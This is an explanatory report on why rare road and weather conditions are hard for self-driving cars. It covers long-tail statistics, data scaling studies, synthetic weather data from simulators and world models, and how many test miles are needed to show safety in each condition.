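Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous condition, and each occurs once per billion miles on average. The fleet then meets one of them about every million miles. After 100 million miles it has had about 100 such encounters, but the probability that it has never met a particular kind is still $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. Even if the developers teach the vehicles to handle every kind the fleet has met, the average distance between encounters with the remaining kinds is only about 1.1 million miles, up from 1 million for all kinds.

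A single condition that occurs once per 10 million miles is far easier to capture. After the same 100 million miles, the fleet has encountered it about 10 times, and the chance that it is missing from the data is about 1 in 22,000.

Philip Koopman (2018), who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, used similar arithmetic to compare two possible scenarios after a billion miles of testing. The first and last rows of the table below show these scenarios, and the middle row shows the example above.

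| Kinds of surprise | Each occurs once per | Kinds met after 100 million miles | Kinds met after 1 billion miles | Distance between surprises once those are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million miles | 63% | Over 99.99% | 22 billion miles |
| 1,000 | 1 billion miles | 10% | 63% | 2.7 million miles |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | 0.1% | 1% | 1.01 million miles |

In all three cases, the fleet starts with one surprise every million miles, so its developers cannot tell from the initial incident rate which case they are in. A billion miles of driving and fixing the surprises solves the problem in the first case but achieves almost nothing in the last.

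Real fleets also miss more than the formula predicts, because driving conditions vary with place and season. A billion miles in Phoenix would include hardly any black ice. Incidents come in clusters, as Waymo's work-zone entries did, so a fleet records some kinds repeatedly and still misses others.

### How error falls as data grow

For the conditions that are in the data, researchers can measure how much more data helps. In many machine-learning tasks, the error $E$ follows a power law in the amount of data $D$:

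$$E = aD^{-b}$$

Halving the error takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much data, which is about 10 times as much if the exponent $b$ is 0.3 and about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.1. Each further halving multiplies the data by the same factor, so cutting the error to a quarter takes about 100 times the original data if $b$ is 0.3 and about a million times if it is 0.1.

Zheng and colleagues trained an end-to-end model on up to 4 million clips, about 30,000 hours of driving, and found that its error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188. If the trend continued, halving the error would take about 40 times as much data, or about 1.2 million hours.

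The error may also approach a floor, $E_\infty$, that more data cannot lower:

$$E = E_\infty + aD^{-b}$$

A large exponent can be misleading when the error also has a floor. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study led by the chip maker NVIDIA, reports an exponent of about 0.4, but also a floor at about 93% of the error the model reached with 8,192 hours of data. According to the fitted curve, reducing that error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and reducing it by 5% would take about 273,000 more.

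The error floor depends on the network as well as the data. The NVIDIA team's network with 31.5 million adjustable settings needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the best result of its network with 18.4 million. The team's forecasts tended to be too optimistic. A curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that the model would reach a given error with 4,793 hours of data, but it needed 8,192.

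### What the driving studies measured

The errors above come from open-loop tests, in which the model proposes a path for a recorded scene and the researchers compare it with the human driver's path. The model never controls the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, so a small steering error changes the situation it faces next.

The NVIDIA team trained on camera images from more than 10 countries and kept the training and test areas separate, which prevents leakage of the kind that probably inflated some of the road-surface scores. Their main open-loop measure, the distance between the predicted and actual positions 3 seconds ahead, fell from 0.94 m with 4,096 hours of data to 0.91 m with 8,192. In the closed-loop test, they measured how far the car drove before leaving the drivable area on two simulated highway routes with little traffic. That distance stopped improving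 at about 1 km once the training set reached 256 hours.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours (about 5.6 million miles) of manual driving by Waymo's trained specialists. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model received 5 seconds of positions and movements, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and predicted the next 11 seconds. Training error fell as a power law in total computation, again towards a floor. The best use of ten times the computation was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on 2.8 times as much data.

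Closed-loop results improved too. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a simulated 30-second drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell steadily as they increased the computation, though they caution that the range they tested was too narrow to establish a law.

| Study | Data | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result | Separate results for weather or surface |
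|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Power law in computation, with a floor | Failures kept falling | None |
| *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* | 8,192 hours | Exponent about 0.4, with a floor | No gain after 256 hours | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Exponent 0.188 | Route following kept improving, safety gains slowed | None |

The closed-loop results differ partly because the models had different inputs. Waymo's models received clean lists of objects, which are much the same in a simulator as on the road, while NVIDIA's had to interpret artificial images after training on real ones. NVIDIA's researchers also point out that human drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so a model that only imitates them has few examples of how to recover. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports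 the idea that the training method matters. The study's imitation model approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes, while a model that learned by trial and error in a simulator had far fewer collisions after training on at most 10,000 scenes.

None of the scaling studies measured results for rare weather or surfaces separately. Waymo's study could hardly have done so, because its models received no information about whether the road was wet. About 5% of NVIDIA's data, roughly 400 hours, came from snow or ice and another 25% from wet roads, so its study could have reported on these conditions. NVIDIA kept these shares similar in every dataset but reported only overall results and results for lane keeping, lane changes and turns.

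The overall error is a poor measure of how a model performs in a rare condition. If icy roads made up 1 example in 2,000 and the model's error on them was ten times the average, they would account for only 0.5% of the total error. The model could get much worse on ice while the published curve continued to improve.

### Choosing rare scenes instead of random ones

Zheng and colleagues tested whether choosing data carefully can improve a model without enlarging the training set. They picked two types of scenario that their model handled badly, changing lanes near a side road and merging from a side road onto a main road. They added clips of each type but kept the total at 2 million clips.

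| Scenario | Clips of this type | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 4,972 → 7,218 | −9.7% |
| Lane change | 4,972 → 21,836 | −32.9% |
| Merge | 643 → 1,485 | −16.9% |
| Merge | 643 → 2,569 | −22.8% |

For the merge, 1,926 extra clips cut the error by 22.8%. According to the study's power law, the same improvement in the average error would require quadrupling the whole dataset by adding about 6 million random clips, roughly 3,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because the power law may not apply to this scenario, but the difference is so large that the conclusion probably still holds.

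This is good evidence for searching out rare scenes, but Zheng and colleagues measured the improvement in open loop and don't report whether other scenarios got worse. The two scenarios that improved are also both traffic manoeuvres, and the result may not carry over to road surfaces. Extra clips of a merge show the model what to do, but black ice may look the same as a damp road in the clips.

### Could a large fleet meet nearly everything?

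Tesla claims the highest mileage, about 200 million miles a day, which would take its fleet to a billion miles in five days. At that rate, the fleet would meet practically all of the 1,000 kinds in the earlier example within 50 days. It would meet 63% of Koopman's 100,000 kinds in 500 days and 99% in a little over six years. Human drivers would handle most of these encounters, and those recordings would show what a person did.

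A milder version of this view is common. Experts in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) think the problems of snow can be overcome with more training data and time. This is plausible for snow, which is rare in Waymo's data but not in Toronto, so Waymo can collect more data by driving there in winter.

However, a car must also save a recording when it encounters the rarest conditions. If its triggers save only one encounter in ten, collection takes more than sixty years instead of six. One clip of each condition may also be too little to learn from, and road conditions and local rules change in the meantime. More recordings also can't add information that the sensors never captured.

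### Could a model manage without meeting everything?

A model that generalises well would need much less data. If it can learn the 17 separate states of surface, markings and air that make up the earlier 320 combinations, and combine what it has learned, it doesn't need examples of every combination. Waymo takes this approach, and describes its software as one system that can drive in both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver.

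Zheng and colleagues found some evidence for this by removing two scenario types from training, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. After training on 50,000 clips of other scenarios, the model did worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million clips, the gap nearly closed, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on some familiar scenarios. It had apparently combined what it learned from fast driving with what it learned from steering around obstacles at low speed.

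Road conditions don't always combine so simply. Cold air and a damp road are both common, but together, just below freezing, they can cut the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a similar example from traffic. A car at a fixed stop sign should stop and then continue when the way is clear, even if someone is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the same sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it round.

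How well a model generalises may also depend on the sensor. In the SnowyLane simulations, summer training prepared a lidar detector for snow much better than it prepared most of the camera detectors.

Good average scores may also hide poor judgement in unusual scenes. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested planners on 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. They asked reviewers whether the planner's path added a danger that the human driver's path had avoided. It did in 65% of scenes for a planner called Poutine and 51% for one called RAP, even though Poutine's paths were closer on average to the human ones. The reviewers counted every plausible threat, so these percentages are not crash rates. The scaling studies mostly measured distance from the human path, and these results show that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee safer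 driving.

Jeon and colleagues found a possible reason. When they removed surrounding vehicles from simulated scenes, which should have made driving easier, the models drove worse. Apparently, they had learned to rely on vehicles irrelevant to the task. The models also recognised the important vehicle too late in near-collisions.

### Is the tail too heavy for either?

Koopman believes that unusual situations are effectively infinite, and that neither collecting them nor generalising from them will cover enough in the foreseeable future. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Koopman's examples include ordinary things that are missing from the training data. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because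 the data contained no rain or road works.

He also doubts that adding examples always fixes a known problem, citing Waymo's trouble with school buses. Waymo said its software update of 17 November 2025 had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for them, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. Stopped school buses are not rare, and the district had tried to help Waymo train its cars. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes bad habits hard to remove, though he calls this speculation.

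Liu and Feng share Koopman's concern about rare events but are more hopeful about solving the problem. They argue that the amount of data needed grows dramatically as events become rarer, and propose training only on the rare events as one way round this. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduced Koopman's argument, also accepts that developers can generalise from recorded surprises to classes of unusual situations, but questions whether a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing can ever be enough.

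The heavy-tail argument also has weaknesses. Koopman has not measured how heavy the tail is, and his 2018 slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He also defines any mistake by a self-driving car, other than an equipment fault, as an edge case that its training didn't cover well enough. This definition is so broad that no mistake could count against his view, and a mistake caused by wrong priorities in the car's planner would be blamed on a gap in the training data.

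A car may not need to identify every condition, either. Koopman describes slowing down because a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it looked odd to him. He worked out only afterwards that a leash he couldn't see was stretched between them. Slowing down would have been right for many other oddities too. A car could also slow down, or ask remote staff for help, if it could recognise that a scene was unfamiliar. Koopman accepts this in principle and considers remote staff essential, but he warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes.

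### Results that would separate these views

A company could estimate how heavy the tail is from its own incident records. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds of incident that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. This approximates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. In the example with 1,000 kinds, about 90 of the first 100 incidents would be the only one of their kind, so the chance would be about 90%. After 3 billion miles it would fall to about 5%, but with Koopman's 100,000 kinds it would still be 97%.

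The answer depends on how the company defines a kind of failure. Waymo's 24 known entries into freeway work zones could count as one kind or, if separated by layout, as several. If they are one kind, the repetition comes from a problem with the repair rather than a heavy tail of rare failures. Engineers would have to define the categories before counting.

Testing generalisation would require a version of Zheng and colleagues' experiment with road conditions in place of manoeuvres. Developers could train models on increasing amounts of data that include wet roads, concrete and darkness but never all three together, then test them in closed loop on wet concrete at night. If the error fell to the level seen in familiar conditions as the data grew, that would support relying on generalisation. If it fell only after they added recordings of the missing combination, that would strengthen the case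 for a larger fleet. If it stayed high even then, they would need to examine the sensors, the labels or the training method.

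## Producing missing conditions with simulation and generated video

If a fleet has no recordings of a condition, developers can try to generate some. They can compute a scene from physical equations, alter a recorded scene to show different weather, or use a world model, a generative model that produces sensor data showing how a driving scene could look and unfold. All three can produce a wet road, but it is much harder to produce one that is useful for training a driving system to handle real wet roads.

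### Computing the scene from equations

A physical simulator starts with a three-dimensional model of a street and repeats a cycle of calculations, perhaps a hundred times per simulated second. It uses tyre equations to turn the steering and brake commands into forces, and calculates the car's new speed and position from those forces. It then calculates how much light reaches each camera pixel and how strong an echo each laser pulse returns.

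For a camera in fog, engineers usually use Koschmieder's law:

$$I = J e^{-\alpha d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\alpha d}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness the camera records, $J$ the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance and $\alpha$ the extinction coefficient. Suppose visibility is 100 m and a dark car is 50 m away. On a scale from 0 to 255, the car has a brightness of 40, the road around it 80 and the fog 200. The camera then records 164 for the car and 173 for the road, so the difference between them shrinks from 40 to 9.

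*FogDrive* (2026) uses this law for cameras, and a similar one for lidar, to simulate about 660 scenes at several fog densities. Each foggy scene has a clear version that is otherwise identical. Real recordings rarely have one, because the traffic and light have changed by the time the fog arrives.

The formula needs the distance to every pixel. A simulator provides these distances, but software that adds fog to a real photograph must estimate them. If the software places the car at 100 m instead of 50 m, the car's brightness becomes 192 and the car almost disappears. The fog's own brightness must also be realistic, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* based its estimates on an analysis of more than 2,000 real foggy images.

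Simulating rain and snow takes more inputs, including drop size, the depth of water on the road and the friction coefficient. If an engineer guesses these badly, the result can be wrong even when the equations are correct. Detailed scenes also take a lot of work to build. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* that physics engines are very flexible but costly and hard to scale.

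Simulators also leave things out. CARLA, the simulator used for SnowyLane, has no built-in snow. A study from the engineering company Bosch lists CARLA's weather settings, which include fog, puddles and wetness but not friction. A car in CARLA therefore brakes as well in a downpour as on a dry road unless an engineer lowers the tyres' grip separately.

A learned model can correct some of these errors. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines equations for rain and snow with a network that adjusts the simulated lidar signals to resemble real ones. The paper reports a close match in signal strength and better object detection. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) trains a single generator for several conditions, using both real and physically simulated scans.

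### Repainting a recorded scene

Image translation takes an image shot in clear weather and changes only the weather. Its main advantage is that the existing labels can be reused, because a pixel that showed a pedestrian in sunshine should still show one in the rain. If the software moves or deletes the pedestrian, the label becomes wrong.

Adding simple effects to existing images is the way to simulate rain that takes the least computing. Software can make the colours greyer, darken the image and draw pale streaks across it, often quickly enough to do so during training. These effects add falling rain but leave the road looking dry.

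In the Bosch study *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick set out to train a translation network on pairs of images that differ only in the weather. They ran random traffic in CARLA in clear weather, saved the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, and replayed the same scenes in fog, in rain and at night.

The simulated images looked artificial, so the researchers used a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise, to redraw them and add snow. The model also distorted some objects, so they blended its output with the original simulation, giving the diffusion image a weight of 80% for road pixels but only 10% for cars. They then trained the translation network mainly on simulated pairs, with 10% real clear-weather images mixed in. The trained network turned real clear-weather photographs from the ACDC dataset into bad-weather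 versions.

They tested the data on semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel with a class such as road, car or person. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the correct label overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers, averaged over all classes. The baseline was REIN, a network trained on the Cityscapes street dataset and then on ACDC's clear images.

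Shapiro and colleagues report a score of 78.57% on the adverse part of ACDC's test set. The only real adverse images they used in training were 20 unlabelled ones per condition, to match colours. The score needs some caution because they give none for their own baseline on the same images, although they list a published REIN result of 77.6%. They also report 78.57 as the baseline's score on clear validation images, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. On adverse validation images, their data raised the score only from 75.1% to 75.5%.

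The results for each condition are more informative. The table shows validation scores in percent. The last column divides the gain from synthetic data by the gain from real bad-weather images:

$$\text{share} = \frac{S - B}{R - B}$$

where $B$ is the baseline score, $S$ the score with synthetic data and $R$ the score with real data from all conditions.

| Condition | Baseline | Simple effects | Combined synthetic data | Real bad-weather data | Share of the real-data gain |
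|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 83.48 | 83.32 | 83.35 | 85.53 | None |
| Rain | 78.65 | 79.51 | 78.98 | 82.35 | 9% |
| Snow | 76.97 | 77.79 | 77.85 | 82.54 | 16% |
| Night | 57.81 | 60.61 | 60.48 | 62.12 | 62% |

The combined synthetic data raised the score by 2.67 points at night, but by only 0.88 in snow and 0.33 in rain, and lowered it by 0.13 in fog. Simple effects alone did slightly better at night and in rain. The combined data included those effects and images from two shortened versions of the pipeline, so the table doesn't show how much the more elaborate steps contributed. In a separate object detection test, the best version didn't use the diffusion model.

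Clear images improved the most, by 3.15 points, and account for much of the overall gain of 1.39 points. Readers could easily mistake the overall gain for progress in bad weather.

### Making the road wet as well

Two studies from 2026 tried to make the weather more convincing. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) developed CascadeRS, which adds rain to a scene. Existing networks first estimate the distance to each pixel and mark the ground. CascadeRS then mirrors part of the scene onto the road and blurs it to make reflections, adds puddles, adds fog, and draws rain streaks in ten layers from near to far. These four steps need no training data.

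CascadeRS generates puddle outlines from random noise, so water doesn't necessarily collect where the road dips. It also leaves out drops on the lens, which are common in the real rain images in ACDC.

In a user study, 77 participants ranked its images as more realistic than those from three other methods. To test whether the images improved recognition in real rain, the researchers trained SegFormer, a segmentation network, on Cityscapes with 9% of the images replaced by rainy versions, then tested it on ACDC.

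| Training images | mIoU on real rain | Score weighted by area |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 42.6% | 78.2% |
| With streaks and fog over dry roads | 38.8% | 77.5% |
| With CascadeRS | 42.7% | 80.6% |

Adding rain to training images but leaving the roads dry made the network worse. Making the surfaces wet too avoided this loss, but the average score over all classes hardly changed. The area-weighted score rose because roads and pavements, which fill much of the image, improved most. When 30% of the images were rainy, their scores rose by 10 and 13 points, while scores for rarer classes such as buses and bicycles tended to fall or vary more between runs. A second network, GCNet, improved on both measures. Object detection showed no consistent benefit.

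In *RealWeather*, published in August 2026, Ning, Wang and colleagues removed rain, snow or fog from real recordings to make approximate clear versions, then trained a model to turn those back into the originals. The model therefore learned from real tyre splashes and moving wipers. The team used 7,000 bad-weather clips and 1,000 clear ones, each two seconds long.

A vision-language model rated the videos' realism at 4.99 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.82 for the best alternative. The researchers also checked whether lane lines, pedestrians and vehicles stayed in place. Extra training that penalised changes raised the overlap with their original positions from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining error may be harmless for a large object, but it matters more for thin lines. If a line 3 pixels wide moves sideways by 1 pixel, the overlap falls to 0.5.

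Ning and colleagues did not train a detector or planner on the videos, so the study shows that the images look better but doesn't show whether they improve driving. The method is also slow. Eight NVIDIA B200 processors produce 2.5 frames per second, so an hour of video from one camera at 25 frames per second takes ten hours. Users can ask for puddles or snow but can't specify exactly where to put them.

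### Generating whole scenes

A world model can also change the road, the traffic and the car's path. During training, the software adds noise to compressed video and the model learns to remove it. To generate a new video, the model starts with pure noise and gradually turns it into a scene that fits inputs such as a text description, earlier frames or a map. Some models also accept steering and braking commands, so driving software can react to the generated scene and affect what happens next.

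Waymo (2026) announced a model of this type in February, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can control Waymo's model with driving commands, scene layouts or text. It produces both camera images and lidar data, and can convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors might have recorded.

The examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tropical street under snow, a tornado, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. They show that the model can generate such scenes, but Waymo gives no measurements showing how closely the generated lidar matches real scans, how its driving software performed in the scenes, or whether training on them reduced errors on the road. Its claim that the software has driven billions of virtual miles refers to simulation in general and doesn't provide these measurements.

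The San Antonio flood came two months after the announcement. The company hasn't said whether it used scenes like the generated flood to train or test the software involved, so the incident doesn't prove that the generated flood was useless. The car had already detected the water, so better pictures of floods would not by themselves have made it stop.

Ren and colleagues at NVIDIA built a pipeline that draws lane lines, road edges and boxes for other vehicles from the car's point of view. A language model rewrites the scene's description for different weather, and the world model generates a matching video. Another model expands the video to several camera views. An automatic check then discards videos with obvious faults, such as disappearing objects or distorted shapes. Only 3% of videos failed this check.

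The researchers trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips plus one altered or generated clip for each. The table gives the detector's F1 scores on real test clips.

| Test condition | Real clips only | With simple effects | With generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 |

The generated videos improved performance on a driving task in every condition. In rain and fog, simple effects achieved about half of this improvement. The gain in fog also shrank from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. Ren and colleagues attribute this to saturation and expect more varied synthetic data to help further. Another explanation is that generated video mostly substitutes for real recordings a developer lacks, which would still make it valuable for rare conditions.

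The method also relies on real data. NVIDIA adapted the world model using about 20,000 hours of its own driving recordings, whereas 2,000 clips of 20 seconds total about 11 hours. Some of the improvement may come from real rain and fog in the generator's much larger training set, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for a condition missing from both datasets.

### A wet road with dry grip

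A generated video can look realistic but show the wrong physics. Suppose a recorded car brakes from 50 km/h at 5 m/s² and stops in 19 m. Translation software then covers the road in snow but leaves the car's movement unchanged. At a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.2, the tyres allow only about 2 m/s², so the car would need about 49 m to stop. A planner trained on the clip would learn to brake far too late.

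Image translation is particularly prone to this error because it keeps the original movements to preserve the labels. In Shapiro and colleagues' replayed traffic, too, every car in the rain follows the path it took in sunshine. Keeping the original movements is harmless when a network only labels pixels, but it matters when a planner learns how much distance to leave or how other drivers behave around a puddle.

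World models generate movement as well as appearance, but usually without calculating tyre forces. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that current video models do not enforce physical laws, though the statistical patterns they reproduce often agree with physics. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark that includes friction, describes the accuracy of vehicle dynamics in driving world models as "largely unmeasured". Developers could test it by giving the same braking command on generated dry, wet and snowy roads and comparing the stopping distances with those the tyre equations predict.

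For an existing clip, they could calculate the forward and sideways accelerations, $a_x$ and $a_y$, and reject it if

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} > \mu g$$

This check catches movements that are impossible on the intended surface. It doesn't catch a driver who is too bold but stays within the friction limit, and someone still has to choose the friction coefficient μ.

Generated sensor returns can be wrong too. When Ren and colleagues asked their model for rain, it produced lidar scans with more missing points, as expected on a wet road, which they illustrate with pictures. To train a detector on such scans, developers would also need to check whether the right number of points disappears at each distance and angle, which they could do by comparing the generated scans with real ones from a wetted test track.

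One response is to train the generator on better examples. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) combines real driving with CARLA simulations of collisions and cars leaving the road. The simulations add violent movements that are rare in ordinary recordings, but they carry over any mistakes in the simulator's friction settings. *World Models* also suggests combining generated images with a physics engine. The engine could calculate how far the car slides while the world model draws the scene, provided both use the same road condition.

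### Training on synthetic data, testing on real roads

Image quality scores are not enough to judge whether generated data is useful. *FogDrive* found that two common measures of image similarity failed to predict how well detectors performed. The better test is to train one model with the generated data and another without it, then compare them on real recordings of the condition.

Both models also need the same amount of training. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the carmaker Xiaomi EV, note that earlier studies often trained first on synthetic images and then on real ones, which gave the model twice as many passes through the data as the real-only baseline. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the baseline's passes to match, its mean average precision rose from 34.5 to 38.4. Models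 that used data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

Their own method scored 38.7 with 420 added samples. It inserts objects into real videos instead of changing the weather, so this small gain isn't evidence about rain or snow. The warning still applies to weather studies. Ren and colleagues added a generated clip for every real one, which doubled the number of clips in each pass, so the comparison with simple effects is fairer than the comparison with real clips alone.

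A useful experiment on icy roads would compare four versions of the driving system, all trained equally. One would train on real data without ice, one on the same data with simple effects, one on the same data with generated ice, and one on data with real ice. Developers would test each version on streets and drives left out of training and repeat the runs to measure chance variation. They would also test on dry roads, in case training on generated ice made the car brake needlessly.

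Results need to be reported separately for each condition because the images that most improve detection in a condition don't always show that condition. When Shapiro and colleagues trained a detector on clear images plus real fog images, its average precision in fog was 44.6. Replacing the fog images with real snow images raised it to 51.4. As with K-Radar, scores for different conditions aren't directly comparable, because the objects in the images differed in size and difficulty.

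### Who thinks of the rare event?

Generated data can cover events no fleet has met. Engineers don't have to wait for snow in New Orleans, and they can simulate a flooded street without putting anybody in danger. But someone must first think of the event, just as somebody had to ask for floating furniture before the model could draw it. In their survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) find that older methods, which rely on rules, expert knowledge or recorded data, often produce too little variety.

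This objection is weaker than it seems for road conditions. Engineers can already name black ice, floods and closed lanes, and they can specify what may vary and let software search the combinations instead of imagining each one. For example, a simulator that varied clothing colour at random could have revealed the problem with yellow clothing that Koopman's team found, even if nobody had suspected yellow. Someone would still have had to think of varying the clothing.

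General video models are another way to produce missing conditions. Waymo argues that Genie 3 can generate situations Waymo's cars never recorded because it learned from an enormous range of videos. This argument is strong where the missing knowledge is visual, since videos unrelated to driving show how water surrounds a house or how a tree falls. A language model could also propose scenes that an engineer would overlook.

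But ordinary video has no lidar returns or tyre friction measurements. People also tend to film dramatic floods more than slightly slippery bends, so the model may learn less about conditions that look harmless. Generated scenes are most convincing for finding failures that begin with something visible. If a car fails to recognise a generated flood, engineers can flood a test track and check whether it makes the same mistake with real water.

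## Testing whether the system is safe in each condition

A computer-generated flood can reveal a fault before a car drives through real water. But after finding and fixing faults, a company still doesn't know how often the repaired system will fail. To find out, it needs tests planned for each condition and, eventually, many miles driven in that condition.

### A test plan for icy streets

A company that wants to add icy streets to the operational design domain of its driverless taxis could work through these steps in order, so that the public is exposed to the system only after it has passed the safer tests.

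| Step | What engineers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List the conditions | Describe ice, slush, slopes and darkness with measurable ranges | Somebody has to think of each condition |
| Choose combinations | Pick a set small enough to test | Most combinations stay untested |
| Use closed tracks and weather chambers | Brake repeatedly for a dummy on a surface with a known μ | Few street layouts and no real traffic |
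| Simulate | Vary speed, slope and timing over thousands of runs | Wrong friction or sensor models |
| Drive with a specialist at the wheel | Cover ordinary routes all winter | Takeovers hide what the car would have done |
| Release within limits | Start with a few cars on ploughed, slow streets | Too few miles to measure rare crashes |
| Monitor | Count failures on ice separately | Requires a record of the miles driven on ice |

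Engineers should set the pass criterion before each test. For example, on a slippery street with μ = 0.2, a car with 30 m of clear road and a half-second delay must approach at 22 mph or less to stop in time. A test that starts at 15 mph checks the brakes but not whether the car would have slowed down on its own, so the test has to include the approach.

A weather chamber is a hall or tunnel in which machines produce fog, rain or snow at a controlled rate. Engineers can test each new software version in the same rain, which they can't do outdoors. But they can't test detection at 100 m in a 50 m chamber, and artificial drops may differ in size from real ones.

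A careful specialist test driver takes over early on ice, and engineers then have to simulate what the car would have done. If the simulated road has more grip than the real ice, some takeovers that prevented a crash will look unnecessary.

Waymo tests for winter in a similar way, using road driving, closed courses and simulation. Its pictures also show a car in a snow chamber. The company's post on winter driving gives no pass criteria for snow or ice, although Waymo has published a paper on its general release criteria.

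### Covering combinations

Engineers can't test every combination of conditions on a track, so they often make sure that every pair of conditions occurs in at least one test. For example, three surfaces, three states of the markings and three kinds of light make 27 combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair. Each cell in the table below gives the light for one test.

| Surface | Clear markings | Worn markings | Hidden markings |
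|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | Low sun | Night |
| Wet | Low sun | Night | Day |
| Icy | Night | Day | Low sun |

The plan includes wet roads with worn markings, wet roads in low sun, and worn markings in low sun, but never all three together. If the lane detector fails only when all three coincide, it will pass all nine tests. Such a failure is plausible because flat lines in the Austrian marking test were hardest to detect in rain at dusk with glare. The same method would test only 20 of the 320 combinations of road and weather from the first section.

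One pass in the "wet" row doesn't cover every wet road either, because their grip varies so much.

Conditions that aren't on the list can account for most of the risk even if they are very rare. Suppose the system never has a fatal crash in the listed conditions, which make up 99.9% of all miles, but has one every 50,000 miles in the remaining 0.1%. Overall, that is 2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is worse than human drivers, even though the system passed every listed case. Developers also repair the software until it passes the list, so a perfect score partly measures how well they have fitted the system to those tests.

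### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still be unable to tell ice from water. Engineers call this field "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed brake circuit.

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the system behaves dangerously in them and whether the developer knows about them.

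| | System behaves safely | System behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Rain in which the car reliably slows down | Floodwater that the car drives into |
| Unknown | An odd reflection with no effect on the car | An untested mix of spray and low sun that hides a cyclist |

When developers know of a danger, they change the system or restrict where it drives, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They search for unknown dangers by, for example, simulating random combinations of conditions, taking long drives on varied routes and analysing incidents. They can then work on the dangers they find.

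The standard requires a developer to argue that the risk from unknown dangers is low enough, since proving that none remain would be impossible. Developers usually do this by setting a target, such as a number of miles without a dangerous event. A known danger can also persist after a fix, as it did when Waymo's vehicles repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes.

### How many miles without a death?

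Suppose a system causes fatal crashes at random at an average rate of $r$ per mile. The probability that it has none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate for human drivers has been around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. To show with 95% confidence that a system is no worse than 1.2, a company needs

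$$n = \frac{3}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million. Even a good system can easily miss the target. If its true rate were half the human one, it would get through 250 million miles without a death only about 22% of the time.

If only 1 mile in 200 is snowy and all the evidence has to come from snow, the company must drive 200 times as far, or 50 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 250 million miles would take about 14 months and 50 billion about 240 years. The software would change many times in between, and strictly speaking each new version needs its own evidence. The human death rate in snow may also differ from 1.2, so a fair comparison would need the rate for snow.

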